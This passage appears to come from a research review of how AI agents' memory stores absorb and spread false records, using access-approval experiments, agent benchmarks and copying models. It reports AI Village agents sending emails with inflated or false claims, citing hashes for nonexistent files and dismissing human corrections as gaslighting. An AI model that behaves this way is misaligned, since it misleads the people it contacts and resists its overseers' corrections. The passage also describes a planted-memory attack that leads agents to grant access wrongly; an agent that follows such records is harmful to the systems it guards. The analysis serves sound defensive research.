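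That instruction would not help with personal memory because, as with search hints, the model has no knowledge of its own to use instead. Resistance also depends on how well known a fact is. In another test, Claude gave its own answer before seeing the contradicting sentence, then switched for 95% of obscure facts and 72% of well-known ones. Nearly everything in a personal memory store is more obscure than the least-known film in that study.

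A remembered opinion can affect even questions that have nothing to do with the user. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added mistaken memories to factual questions, such as the user having learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. Providing the original conversation did not prevent the problem. On a similar task, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 49% without memory to 31% with the full dialogue, although the longer context may account for some of the drop.

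Asking the model again is unlikely to expose the error. The three small models in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) often gave consistent wrong answers when the context was misleading, so a developer who compares repeated answers could find no disagreement.

### An outdated role with no attacker

The failure in Kwon's main experiment, which used a planted note, can also happen without an attack, when everyone is honest. Kwon wrote conversations in which Alice really had become an admin and someone mentioned it early on, before a series of unrelated messages. By the time the agent handled her requests, she was a viewer again.

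In half of the conversations, someone mentioned that Alice had lost the role. Mem0 and LangMem both recorded the change, and the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, made no wrong approvals. In the other half, the change happened where the memory system had no access to it. Both products kept the promotion as a plain fact, and the agent wrongly approved 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Each figure is based on 16 requests across four conversations, so the difference between the products is a single request.

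The record is out of date rather than false, but the answering model can't distinguish the two. Kwon argues that the stored fact carries no trace of its age, but the Mem0 record includes a date, "around June 19, 2026". With that date, a cautious model could treat a role from June as possibly out of date in November. LangMem's version is worse in this respect because it records that Alice became an admin "last week", which will look recent whenever a model reads it.

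### Labels and instructions to distrust memory

Kwon tried two warnings. In the first, Kwon labelled the value as recorded earlier and never verified. In the second, Kwon called the value unreliable and told the agent to escalate any decision that depended on it. The table shows the percentage results for the access task, first when the memory was wrong and then when it was right.

| Model | Wrong approvals, no warning | With label | With distrust instruction | Needless escalations, with label | With distrust instruction |
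|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 18 | 0 | 42 | 100 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 77 | 33 | 0 | 74 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 | 77 | 71 | 0 | 19 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77 | 77 | 0 | 14 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The label had no effect on wrong approvals by GPT-4o mini and Qwen. It helped the two Claude models, but it also made them escalate many requests that they should have granted or denied. In the test with Mem0's own records, the label reduced wrong approvals from 72% to an average of 38%. Kwon's summary that models ignore the label is therefore true only of some models in some tests.

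With the distrust instruction, the agent made no wrong approvals, but the last column shows that this was because it escalated every decision instead of making any itself. It had to escalate whenever a decision depended on memory, and every decision did, because Alice's remembered clearance was the only information it had about her.

This can still be the right policy when mistakes are expensive. Suppose that a fraction p of records are wrong, that acting on a wrong one costs L, and that each escalation costs c. Trusting memory costs pL per decision on average, and escalating every decision costs c, so escalation is cheaper when

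p > c / L.

If a wrong approval costs £1,000 and a human check costs £5, escalating every case is cheaper once more than one record in 200 is wrong. But then the agent saves no work, and the developer could leave the memory out.

Zhan and colleagues had much more success with a different label. Their system worked out which message supported each record and marked whether the record could authorise an action. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. This label specifies what the agent may do with a record, whereas "unverified" leaves the agent to decide. They chose the answering model for how well it had followed correct labels in earlier trials, so other models might do worse.

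### Keeping doubt in the record

Kwon prefers to preserve doubt when the record is written. In this approach, the writer model's prompt requires it to keep words such as "probably" and "rumour" and never to state a tentative claim as fact. When the original statement was hearsay about Alice, this change cut wrong approvals from 45% to 10% and raised escalations from 35% to 70%. When the original statement was confident and correct, the agent made no errors and escalated nothing. Unlike the distrust instruction, the new prompt made the agent cautious only about doubtful records.

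A larger test by Zhan and colleagues supports this. They told seven models to store particular claims, and 55.8% of the claims that the user had not endorsed became more authoritative in memory than they had been in the conversation. When the researchers also told the models to record who made each claim and any uncertainty about it, the figure fell to 9.9%, and the models stored almost as many of the claims as before.

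Kwon thinks doubt affects the model more when it is written into a claim than when it is in a label beside it, because the model can separate a label from the claim and ignore it. That fits many of the results, but Kwon reports no test with the same words in both positions, so the wording of the labels could also explain those results.

Storing the original message is not enough by itself. Without a label, every model except Sonnet 4.6 wrongly approved 72% of requests from the verbatim store, the same share as with Mem0. Sonnet escalated instead, although it had granted access in the wording test when "a user states" introduced the claim, so something else in the casual note must have led it to escalate.

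Careful wording can't help when the speaker had no doubt. A colleague who correctly announces Alice's promotion has no reason to say "probably", so the record will contain no hedge, even after she loses the role. Careful wording also gives little protection against an attacker, who can state a lie confidently.

### Checking memory against a second source

In Kwon's last experiment, the agent could also consult a staff directory that listed Alice's true clearance. Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 made the correct decision every time, without escalating. They approved legitimate requests when the directory and the memory agreed, and followed the directory when the two disagreed.

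The directory was always right, and the instructions called it authoritative, so the experiment does not show how an agent would handle two sources that might both be wrong. An agent with such a directory also doesn't need to remember Alice's clearance. The result is more useful as a design rule that a system should look up whatever it can. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) proposes a similar rule, that an agent should treat a retrieved memory as a hypothesis until it has checked it against its current environment. For example, a coding agent can check whether a file still exists. An assistant planning dinner has no directory of allergies, but it can ask the user about them.

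A model can follow an outdated memory over a correct source if the memory looks more current and plausible. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small Qwen3 models a current value, such as a calendar entry for Room B, along with an old note listing Room A. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, always ignored a plain note but always followed one made to look more current and plausible. The smallest model followed the plain note in 19% of cases and the more plausible one in 63%.

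The larger models read dates more accurately, which may be why a misleading date affected them more. Reliance on the old note jumped once its date was a single day later than that of the current value. If a system rewrites its records and dates each one by its last revision, an old claim could appear newer than the user's correction.

The models in this study are much smaller than those in commercial assistants, and they read fixed text rather than using a functioning memory system. In most cases, they also followed an outdated document at least as readily as an outdated memory, so the problem is not specific to memory. Marking each item with its source and date raised the largest model's accuracy from 41% to 95%, but the smallest model reached only 79%. Removing the outdated item raised accuracy to between 95% and 100% for all four models, though a system can do that only if it can first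 identify which item is out of date.

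## How a wrong note shapes later work and is written again

When an agent acts on a false record, the log of that action becomes part of the transcript that the writer model uses to write new records. Those new records can then reinforce the original error.

### How one error becomes two records

Suppose the store still holds "The user is allergic to peanuts", although it is the user's sister who can't eat them.

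1. The user asks an agent to repeat last week's grocery order. The search returns the false record.
2. The agent takes peanut butter off the order and adds sunflower seed spread.
3. The shop accepts the order and the agent reports that it has finished. The user is busy and doesn't read the details.
4. The writer model reads the log and stores "The user buys sunflower seed spread instead of peanut butter."

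The new record is accurate in a narrow sense, because the purchase happened and the log shows it. The next time the user asks for a snack, the search can return both records, and a shopping habit now seems to suggest that the user has the allergy. But the agent would have bought the spread whether or not the user had an allergy, so the purchase is not evidence of one. If the user later finds and deletes the allergy record, the shopping record remains, and a model that reads it might infer the allergy again.

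When a model only rewrites its notes, the error stays inside the memory store. An agent also leaves traces elsewhere, such as an order, a sent email or an edited file, which can easily be mistaken for independent evidence that the note is correct. The user could stop the error from being reinforced by putting the peanut butter back, but only if the writer model records why they did so, rather than just noting that they like both spreads.

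### What agents copy from earlier attempts

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured a version of this loop in which the records are the agent's own past attempts. After each task, the system can store the task along with what the agent produced. For a new task, it retrieves the records of the most similar past tasks and gives them to the model as examples. The new attempt may then be stored too.

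They tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini as the model:

- **EHRAgent** writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records. It worked through 2,392 questions and saw four past attempts each time.
- **AgentDriver** plans the path of a self-driving car over the next few seconds. It worked through 2,000 traffic scenes with one past attempt each, and succeeded if its path stayed close enough to a reference path.
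- **CIC-IoT Agent** identifies the type of attack on internet-connected devices from features of the network traffic. It worked through 1,200 cases with three past attempts each.

In all three, the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the new output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following, and they also found it in AgentDriver with the stronger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents were copying, because similar tasks usually have similar correct answers.

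Changing the stored outputs gives better evidence. For AgentDriver, Xiong and colleagues retrieved the same examples for each task but replaced the agent's own paths with the reference paths. The agent did worse with its own paths from the start, and the gap widened over time when the system stored every attempt or used a lenient check. Since the tasks and chosen examples were the same, errors in the stored paths must account for the gap. In a separate run, the researchers added random noise to the reference paths that AgentDriver started with. Its success rate dropped quickly within 500 tasks, even though the system stored nothing new.

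When the system stored only successful attempts, the gap closed, and by the end of the run the agent did slightly better with its own paths than with the reference paths. This is possible because a reference path is one acceptable way to drive through a scene, not necessarily the best.

### Storing everything or only what passes a check

Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for what to store, starting each agent with the same 100 or 180 examples. A fixed store added nothing to those examples, while another added every attempt. Under the coarse rule, a language model judged which attempts to keep. Under the strict rule, the software compared each attempt with the known answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed correctly.

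| What the system stored | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting examples only | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that matched the answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Two of the agents would have done better to store nothing new than to store everything, and for the third it made no difference.

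Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) later published a revised version with some different figures. Ida (2026) reproduces the new tables in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a set of slides for a Japanese study group. The results for EHRAgent and AgentDriver hardly changed, but CIC-IoT Agent now scored 71.5% with its starting examples, 59.9% when it stored everything and 85.4% with strict selection. In the revised results, storing everything harmed all three agents.

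With the coarse rule, EHRAgent's accuracy rose from 16.9% to 31.4%, even though well over half of the attempts added to its memory must have been wrong. The judge was only the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. Roughly 1,780 attempts passed, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly. One possible reason for the improvement is that code with a wrong final answer can still show the right way to look something up in a table, but Xiong and colleagues did not test this. A developer who watched only the overall score would have little reason to look for errors in the memory.

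The strict rule did best for every agent, but it requires the right answers, and a system that already had them would not need the agent. Memories of conversations are even harder to check, because there is no answer key for details such as what the user's sister can eat.

### Deleting records that led to failures

A stored attempt can look fine when it goes in and turn out to be a bad example later. Xiong and colleagues therefore tried deleting records according to how well the agent did on the tasks that used them. If each task gets a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the system deletes a record when

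uses > n and (sum of scores on tasks that used the record) / uses ≤ β.

They set n at about five so that one chance failure would not get a record deleted. For EHRAgent with strict scoring, β was 0.7. A record used as an example in six tasks, four of them successful, would average 0.67, which is below β, and be deleted. Strength scores based on recall counts would instead have increased with all six uses.

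The table shows the percentage of tasks completed correctly with and without this rule. The same check decided what to store and scored the later tasks.

| Agent | Strict check, no deletion | Strict check, with deletion | Model's judgement, no deletion | Model's judgement, with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | 38.9 | 42.7 | 31.4 | 32.0 |
| AgentDriver | 50.9 | 51.8 | 37.0 | 34.0 |
| CIC-IoT Agent | 63.3 | 67.7 | 60.7 | 53.1 |

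Deleting records helped all three agents when the scores were reliable, even though every record had already passed the strict check. A correct attempt can still mislead if the new task looks similar but needs a different answer. When the scores came from a model's judgement, deletion made two of the three agents worse, and CIC-IoT Agent dropped below the score it had reached with its starting examples alone. A mistake that the judge consistently approves is stored and then scores well whenever the agent repeats it. A good record can be deleted because the judge wrongly fails the tasks that used it.

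If a personal assistant scored its records by the user's reactions, the false allergy record would have a perfect average after six grocery orders without a complaint.

Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that recent searches had rarely returned. Under strict selection, this cut EHRAgent's store from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering the agent's accuracy. Most of the records were evidently redundant, but this rule, like MemoryBank's, does not check whether records are correct.

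### Notes that stopped changing

Some agents record why they think they failed as well as what they did, which gives the model more room to invent. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studied this in Reflexion, an agent design from 2023. After each failed attempt, a Reflexion agent writes a short note on what went wrong, and it reads its notes before trying again. Each attempt restarts the task with the correct instructions in view.

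Dixit and colleagues use the term memory confabulation for a false account of the task that an agent stores and keeps acting on despite contrary evidence. To count cases automatically, they treated a note as confabulated if it did not name the object that the task was about. They also measured how often an agent wrote the same note again. If the notes are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and |M| is how many there are, the Reflection Repetition Rate is

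RRR is the fraction of notes after the first that have a similarity of at least 0.85 to some earlier note.

The similarity runs from 0 to 1 and compares the text of the notes, not their meaning. The formula leaves out the first note because there is no earlier one to compare it with. If an agent writes five notes and three of the last four are near copies of earlier ones, RRR is 3/4, or 0.75. Dixit and colleagues call the memory frozen when RRR is 0.5 or higher. Because RRR measures repetition rather than falsehood, it is high for an agent that repeats a true note and low for one that words the same false claim differently each time.

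They applied this to existing logs of GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, on 134 of the household tasks in ALFWorld. The agent had up to 15 attempts at each task. It needed at least one note in 50 tasks, and in 16 of those its memory was frozen. The 16 frozen memories contained 121 notes, none of which named the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave.

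Zero out of 121 is an extreme result and should be treated with caution. A note can leave out the object without stating anything false, as in "I should check the other cupboards first." Dixit and colleagues also took the right object for each task from the task's file name. If the files and logs were mismatched, sensible notes would appear to describe the wrong task, and the paper reports no check for this.

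In the logs, RRR also correlated strongly (0.81) with the number of attempts an agent needed. Part of this correlation is built in, because an agent that succeeds after one note has had no chance to repeat itself. Dixit and colleagues recognise that a hard task could also cause both the failures and the repetition, so they ran the 16 tasks again and wiped the agent's memory before every attempt.

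Without memory, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on its first attempt, though they had taken seven and eight attempts with its notes. It failed each of the other 14 ten times in a row without memory, so false notes can't be the main reason those tasks were difficult. The evidence that memory caused harm therefore comes from only two tasks.

Even that comparison is a little unreliable, because the paper gives conflicting accounts of the original runs. According to the text, the agent took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve the frozen tasks, but the results table lists none of the 16 as solved. The figures behind that average add up to 121, the number of notes, so they may be counts of notes, not attempts. If the agent did solve the tasks in the original runs, its notes may have helped with most of the 14 it couldn't solve without them.

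### Replacing the agent's diagnosis with its log

Dixit and colleagues also tried to make the notes more accurate by leaving the agent less to guess. A program searched the log of each failed attempt for actions that had received the reply "Nothing happens" or that the agent had repeated in a loop. It added these to the prompt for the next note, with an instruction to explain those failures and not to invent an interpretation.

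| Condition | Notes naming the right object | Average RRR | Tasks solved out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original notes | 0% | 0.64 | 0 (disputed) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, no memory | – | – | 2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, failures extracted by program | 86% | 0.10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary notes | 100% | 0.53 | 2 |

The notes clearly improved, but the extracted failures may not be the reason, because the new prompt also restated the task and told the model to name the exact objects. A model that has just read "put a cool mug in the coffee machine" will probably mention a mug. Testing the restated task without the extracted failures would show which of them improved the notes.

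The agent solved only one more task than it had with no memory, which could easily be luck. That task was to look at a mug under a desk lamp, and the agent had kept following a search plan from an earlier layout of the room. The extracted failure showed that the plan wasn't working, and the agent then found another lamp.

GPT-4o-mini, which is newer than GPT-3.5-turbo but also dated by now, named the right object in all 142 of its notes. It still solved only as many tasks as the older model had solved without memory, so naming the right object was evidently not enough to make a note useful. Its notes were still repetitive. In one task it wrote them as numbered plans, then sent lines of the plan to the simulator as if they were commands, and the simulator returned "Nothing happens" every time.

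In a small experiment on four programming problems, the program supplied the failing test and the error message, and the agent solved two problems, the same number as before. It failed one that it had previously solved and newly solved another at the first attempt, before it had written any notes.

Dixit and colleagues suggest that agents invent explanations mainly when the only feedback is pass or fail. This is plausible, because an agent told only that it failed has to guess why. But their comparison across four sets of tasks is weak support, because it does not use the same measure for all four. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, they counted a question as frozen if the agent never got it right, whether or not it repeated its notes.

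### False memories in the AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running project in which agents from several companies pursue open-ended goals, such as organising an event or raising money for charity. Each agent has its own computer, and they share a group chat. Kozobarich describes the project as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it, and the next session begins with the shorter version in the prompt. Each summary can leave out the doubts and reasons behind a conclusion, so a later session may see only the conclusion.

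On the project's 63rd day, the agents were planning an event and kept referring to a list of 93 contacts they had supposedly compiled. According to a timeline by AI Digest, which runs the Village, the list never existed. The timeline describes it as a collective hallucination that had spread through the agents' memories. OpenAI's o3 even reported SHA-256 hashes, which are codes calculated from a file's contents, for files that weren't there.

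AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that the agents searched for the list for four days, while several people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Claude Opus then tried to "rebuild" it from its mailbox and produced a mailing list of the other agents and the project's help desk. Claude Sonnet made a similar list that included three venues, and o3's list eventually included some media outlets. These real files now supported the false belief that the list existed, much as a real grocery order had supported the false allergy.

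In the case Kozobarich traces most fully, the agents had built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and they offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, probably an automatic one. The agents treated the reply as evidence that the tool was useful, and wrote this into memory as something to include in all future messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut screening time by 90%. Heifer had sent no new information to support these stronger claims.

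Agents could also record the opposite of a correction. During a game, the agents voted out Claude Code, which had stopped working properly because of a technical fault. An administrator confirmed the fault the next day, but one agent still recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". An agent that read only this entry in a later session would believe that Claude Code had lied about the fault.

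These incidents were selected from a project without a control group, so they can't show how common such errors are. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, and that most contained factual errors, hallucinations or possibly lies. It leaves open whether the agents meant to deceive anyone. This broader count doesn't show how common memory errors are either, because it doesn't separate claims that came from memory from those an agent made up while writing the email.

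The logs behind these accounts can show that a file never existed, that an agent searched for it anyway, and what a memory entry contained, but they can't show why a model did something. For example, the agents also believed that they had lost responses to their sign-up form. According to AI Digest, an organiser told them this was false, but could only guess that one agent had hallucinated the loss and that all of them had then recorded it.

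The agents also commented on their own memories. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote, "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it." Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that its memory keeps conclusions and discards what led to them. Both remarks fit how the Village works, but a model could produce them just from the description of the Village in each session's prompt. The four-day search for a file that never existed is much better evidence that the agents relied on their memories.

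An agent's account of its past can become a source of error. Kozobarich describes an incident, possibly the same search, in which agents spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated and thought the humans who corrected them were gaslighting them. The logs showed that the agents had looked for the document and discussed whether it was real. Claude Opus 4.5 later wrote a history of the Village that presented this as a formative moment, in which the agents chose to trust "their collective experience over official pronouncements". Agents can now search the Village's history, so one that looks up the incident may find a lesson about resisting correction.

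## What a store of self-written notes settles into

The AI Village agents kept adding notes to a memory that they would later read. Any agent does the same if its own replies and actions are fed to the model that writes its notes. After hundreds of notes, a false claim may have disappeared because correct notes outnumber it, or it may have spread to most of the store. A short calculation shows which outcome to expect.

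### The chance that the next note is false

Suppose the store holds n records that all answer the same question, such as who in the user's family can't eat peanuts, and that a fraction f of them are false. The agent reads some of the records, answers the question again and stores its answer as a new record. Let G(f) be the chance that this new record is false.

The store had nf false records. It now has n + 1 records, of which nf + G(f) are false on average, so the expected change in the false share is

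(nf + G(f)) / (n + 1) − f = (G(f) − f) / (n + 1).

The share of false records in the store tends to rise when a new record is more likely to be false than one picked at random from the store, and to fall when it is less likely. If an agent is wrong 30% of the time, the share would slowly fall in a store that is 40% false and rise in one that is 20% false.

In practice, the agent's error rate depends on what it reads. Suppose it draws three of ten records at random and writes down the version that most of them support. There are 120 ways to draw three records from ten. If four records are false, 36 of those draws contain two false records and 4 contain three, so G, the chance that the new record is false, is 40/120, or 1/3. This is below the current share of false records, 0.4, so the share tends to fall. With six false records, G is 2/3, which is above the current share of 0.6, so the share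 tends to rise.

| False records out of 10 | Chance that the next one is false | False share tends to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | Fall |
| 4 | 33% | Fall |
| 5 | 50% | Stay the same |
| 6 | 67% | Rise |
| 8 | 93% | Rise |

The tipping point is five false records, where the store is evenly split. Following the majority of a small sample exaggerates the lead of whichever version is more common, so the store moves further from an even split whether true or false records are ahead.

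These are averages, and a single note can move the share in the opposite direction. If four of ten records are false, the next note changes the false share to either 4/11 (36%) or 5/11 (45%), and two false notes in a row would bring the store to the tipping point. Later notes change the share less because n + 1 keeps growing. In a store of 1,000 records that is 40% false, one more false note adds only 0.06 percentage points.

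### How readily the agent copies a falsehood

A language model doesn't always follow the majority. If one false record sounds more confident or looks more recent than the other two, the model may adopt it even when they both contradict it. Suppose it does so one time in five. With four false records out of ten, half of all draws contain exactly one false record, which adds 1/2 × 1/5 to the chance of a false note and raises it from 33% to 43%. That is above the current 40% share of false records, so a store that would have improved tends to get worse. With three false records the chance is 29%, just below the current 30%. The tipping point therefore moves from five false records to between three and four.

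There is a simple threshold for a single false record. If the agent reads k of the n records, it sees the false one with probability k/n. If it then copies it with probability c, the next note is false with probability ck/n, which is more than the current share of 1/n when

c > 1/k.

An agent that reads three records at a time will tend to spread a lone falsehood if it copies the falsehood more than a third of the times it sees it. Reading more records at a time lowers this threshold, because the agent sees the falsehood more often.

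A sceptical agent has the opposite effect. Suppose it wrote the false version only when all three records supported it. In a store where nine out of ten records are false, its next note would be false 70% of the time. Because that is lower than the 90% already in the store, the correct version would tend to recover.

### One question asked 150 times

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, measured this loop with real models. (They are a different team from the one that built HaluMem.) Their store is append-only, meaning the system adds records but never changes or deletes them. It starts with ten records about an invented company, such as a figure for "Baldrix Holdings". Either one or nine of these records are false, with one digit of the true value changed.

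At each step, the software draws eight records at random, asks the model an ordinary question about the figure and adds the answer to the store. After 150 steps, the store holds 160 records. The prompt contains no warning that a record might be wrong.

From these runs, Chen and colleagues counted how often a model gave a false answer when a given fraction of the retrieved records was false. They call this the copy function, γ. Averaging it over the draws that a store would produce gives

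G(f) = sum over j of P( j of the k retrieved records are false ) × γ( j/k ),

where k is 8. (The paper's introduction describes n as the number of records retrieved, but its equations use n for the size of the store.)

To test whether the copy function explains the outcomes, the researchers replaced each model with a program that gave false answers at the measured rates. They compared how often more than half of the store's records ended up false with the program and with the real models. The table gives these percentages for runs that began with nine false records, with 44 invented facts per model.

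| Model | Actual runs | Predicted from 3 facts | Predicted from 44 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2 | 8.5 | 61.4 |
| Phi-4 | 72.7 | 39.8 | 80.7 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 70.5 | 52.2 | 79.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 81.8 | 55.3 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A copy function measured on three facts predicted far too few bad outcomes for four of the five models. A function measured on 44 facts did much better, but it was measured on the same runs it was predicting. In a fairer test, Chen and colleagues measured the function on half of the facts and predicted the outcomes for the other half. The average error was 7 to 8 percentage points, compared with 28 for the function based on three facts.

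### Mostly true or mostly false

Of these 220 runs, 173 ended with a store at least 51% false (95% on average) and 39 with one no more than 31% false (16% on average). Only eight ended in between, compared with about 45 if outcomes had been evenly spread.

No store could become entirely false, because the one true record from the start always remained. The highest possible share of false records was 159 out of 160, or 99.4%, and half of all runs ended at 98.1% or higher. In a store with 159 false records, a random draw of eight records includes the true one 5% of the time.

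The gap in the middle appears only when the chance of a false answer rises with the number of false records that the reader sees. Starting the store with only two versions of the figure is not enough to produce it. Chen and colleagues checked this by replacing the model with a program that ignored the store and gave the false answer 30% of the time. More than a third of its runs ended between 35% and 50% false.

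The gap also makes the mean misleading. The mean final share was 79.2%, but only 18 of the 220 runs ended within ten percentage points of it. The median was 98.1%, and 150 runs ended that close to it, but it doesn't show that 39 stores recovered. A developer who sees the mean fall from 79% to 70% after a change can't tell whether every store improved a little or about one store in ten switched from mostly false to mostly true. Reporting how many stores end on each side of the gap, with a typical value for each group, would distinguish the two cases.

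Gemma's two most extreme runs ended very differently, although the first draw in both contained seven false records and the true one. In one run, the model answered that draw with the true figure, gave it 148 times in 150 steps and left 7% of the store false. In the other, it answered with the false figure and never wrote the true one.

This was not simply luck, because the two runs concerned different invented facts. Across the 220 runs, the choice of fact accounted for about 58% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of model for 6%. The first 15 runs used only three facts, and eight stores recovered while seven ended mostly false, but the larger sample did not show this near-even split.

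Chen and colleagues could not fully explain why so many stores went wrong. For four of the five models, G(f) was below f at the starting share of 90%, so on average their stores should have begun to improve, but most still ended mostly false. Chance matters a great deal in a store of ten records. They calculated that starting with 80 records should have reduced the spread of outcomes for each model to about a third, but the spread hardly changed.

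Differences between facts could be part of the reason. If a model readily copies some false figures but not others, a copy function averaged over both kinds does not accurately describe either. The model's answers within one run would also tend in the same direction, regardless of the size of the store.

The timing is unexplained too. In 12 of the first 15 runs, the direction the share had moved after two steps matched the final outcome. Chen and colleagues first attributed this to the shrinking effect of each new record, then withdrew the explanation because the share could still have reached either extreme until step 49. They list 87 claims and grade 37 as withdrawn, failed, undecidable or otherwise limited. The work is a preprint, and they plan to release the code and results only after a journal or conference accepts it, so outsiders can't yet check the remaining claims.

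### Real capitals and stronger models

Models have no prior knowledge of an invented company, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 36 real facts about capitals from Wikidata, an open database linked to Wikipedia. They used another real capital as the planted falsehood. Before the test, they asked the models each question ten times with an empty store to measure how reliably the models answered correctly.

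Prior knowledge made the models less likely to copy false records. When all eight retrieved records gave a false capital, the models gave a false answer 71% of the time in the third of cases where prior knowledge was weakest, and 41% in the third where it was strongest. On invented facts, they always gave a false answer. Personal memories are closer to the invented facts, since models have little prior knowledge of either.

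The threshold of 1/k, or 12.5% for a draw of eight, also held for real facts. In runs that began with one false record out of ten, comparing the measured copying rate with the threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 cases (98%). The threshold doesn't depend on what the model knows, but knowledge helps by keeping the copying rate below it. A score of 98% is easier to reach if nearly all runs move in the same direction, so it should be compared with the score of a rule that always makes the more common prediction.

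Larger commercial models did no better than the small ones. Chen and colleagues had predicted that fewer than half of the larger models' runs would end mostly false, but 85% did, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. (A summary figure in the paper appears to give 78.6% for these models, but that is the rate for the five smaller ones.) This is not necessarily poor reasoning, because if nine out of ten records agreed about a company nobody had heard of, a careful person would probably believe them too.

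Misleading records are a weaker explanation for the errors when a store starts with mostly correct ones. In a test of one model on 20 invented facts, half of the stores that began with a single false record ended mostly false. An agent that followed the majority would not have written a false note at the start, because every draw contained at least seven correct records. Stores ended mostly false most often, 75% of the time, when half of their starting records were false, and slightly less often when nine in ten were.

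### What a similarity search changes

These results depend on drawing records at random, which ordinary memory systems don't do. When Chen and colleagues used an embedding search instead, the outcomes changed sharply. The table gives the percentage of stores that ended up with mostly false records.

| Records that the model read | One false record at the start | Nine false records at the start |
|---|---|---|
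| Eight at random | 53 | 93 |
| The eight most similar | 3 | 100 |
| One at random | 0 | 100 |

The question doesn't contain the figure, and the true and false records differ by one digit, so a similarity search has almost no basis for ranking one above the other. In a preliminary check, the search returned the same eight records at every step, and the model kept giving the answer those eight supported, regardless of what it had since added to the store. A search like this keeps a mostly correct store correct, but it also prevents the few true records in a mostly false store from becoming more common.

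Reading one random record has a similar result for a different reason. If the model copies whatever it reads, G(f) equals f, so the false share tends neither to rise nor to fall. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. If the store starts with ten records, one of them false, the chance that the false share ends above one half is about (1/2)⁹, or 0.2%.

The search test was small, with at most three models and ten invented facts. All the records about a fact also had nearly the same wording. Real records vary more, and a search can rank a false one first, as in the noodle example. If it keeps doing so, the agent could keep repeating the error even when most records in the store are correct.

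### When the error level can hold steady

An append-only store can settle at a mix of true and false notes. If an agent ignored its notes and was wrong 30% of the time, it would eventually bring any store to 30% false. G(f) is above f when less than 30% of the store is false and below f when more than 30% is, so the false share moves towards the crossing point at 30% from both sides, whereas it moves away from a tipping point.

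Asadolahi and colleagues found a steady level of this kind in their agent that writes database queries. Its memory also only grows, and it treats a stored answer as trusted if it graded that answer correct. The agent's error rate rose from 32% when none of the answers it retrieved was both trusted and wrong to 61% when all of them were. Its grading accepted 76% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. If f is the share of trusted answers that are wrong, the chance that the next trusted answer is wrong is

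G(f) = 0.76e / ( 0.76e + 0.90(1 − e) ), where e = 0.32 + 0.38f.

The model's predicted share of newly trusted answers that are wrong rises from 28% when none of the trusted answers already in memory are wrong to 66% when all of them are. The two shares are equal at 45%, which is where the model predicts the memory will settle. In the agent's actual memory, 42% of trusted answers were wrong. Without the effect of bad memories on new answers, the model would have predicted 28%. The model's rates came from the same run as the 42%, so the close match supports the model but is not a true forecast.

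The agent avoided the extremes because each new question gave it something to work from besides its memory. Even when it trusted every answer it retrieved and all of them were wrong, it got 39% of questions right, and those correct answers went into the store. In Chen and colleagues' test, the model answered the same question 150 times from the same store, and it had no other source because the facts were invented.

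*RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory with four slots for each task, two for successful attempts and two for failures. In each pair, one slot holds evidence that has held up over time, and the other follows recent changes. A new attempt updates or replaces what is in a slot instead of adding a record, so no task ever has more than four.

Suppose that at each step a good slot turns bad with probability a, and a bad one recovers with probability b. The share of bad slots, x, stops changing on average when as many turn bad as recover:

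a(1 − x) = bx, so x = a / (a + b).

If a good slot has a 2% chance (a) of turning bad and a bad slot has an 8% chance (b) of recovering, the share of bad slots settles at a/(a + b), or 20%, wherever it started. Yang and colleagues prove that this formula gives an upper limit if a is the highest chance of turning bad and b the lowest chance of recovering. In their model, a bad slot holds an unhelpful experience that gets credit for a success because the agent retrieved it alongside useful ones. What it holds isn't necessarily false. The same arithmetic applies to false records, though someone would have to measure a and b for them.

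Replacing records doesn't guarantee a steady level by itself. If each new note overwrites a randomly chosen record in a store of fixed size n, the expected change in the false share is

(G(f) − f) / n,

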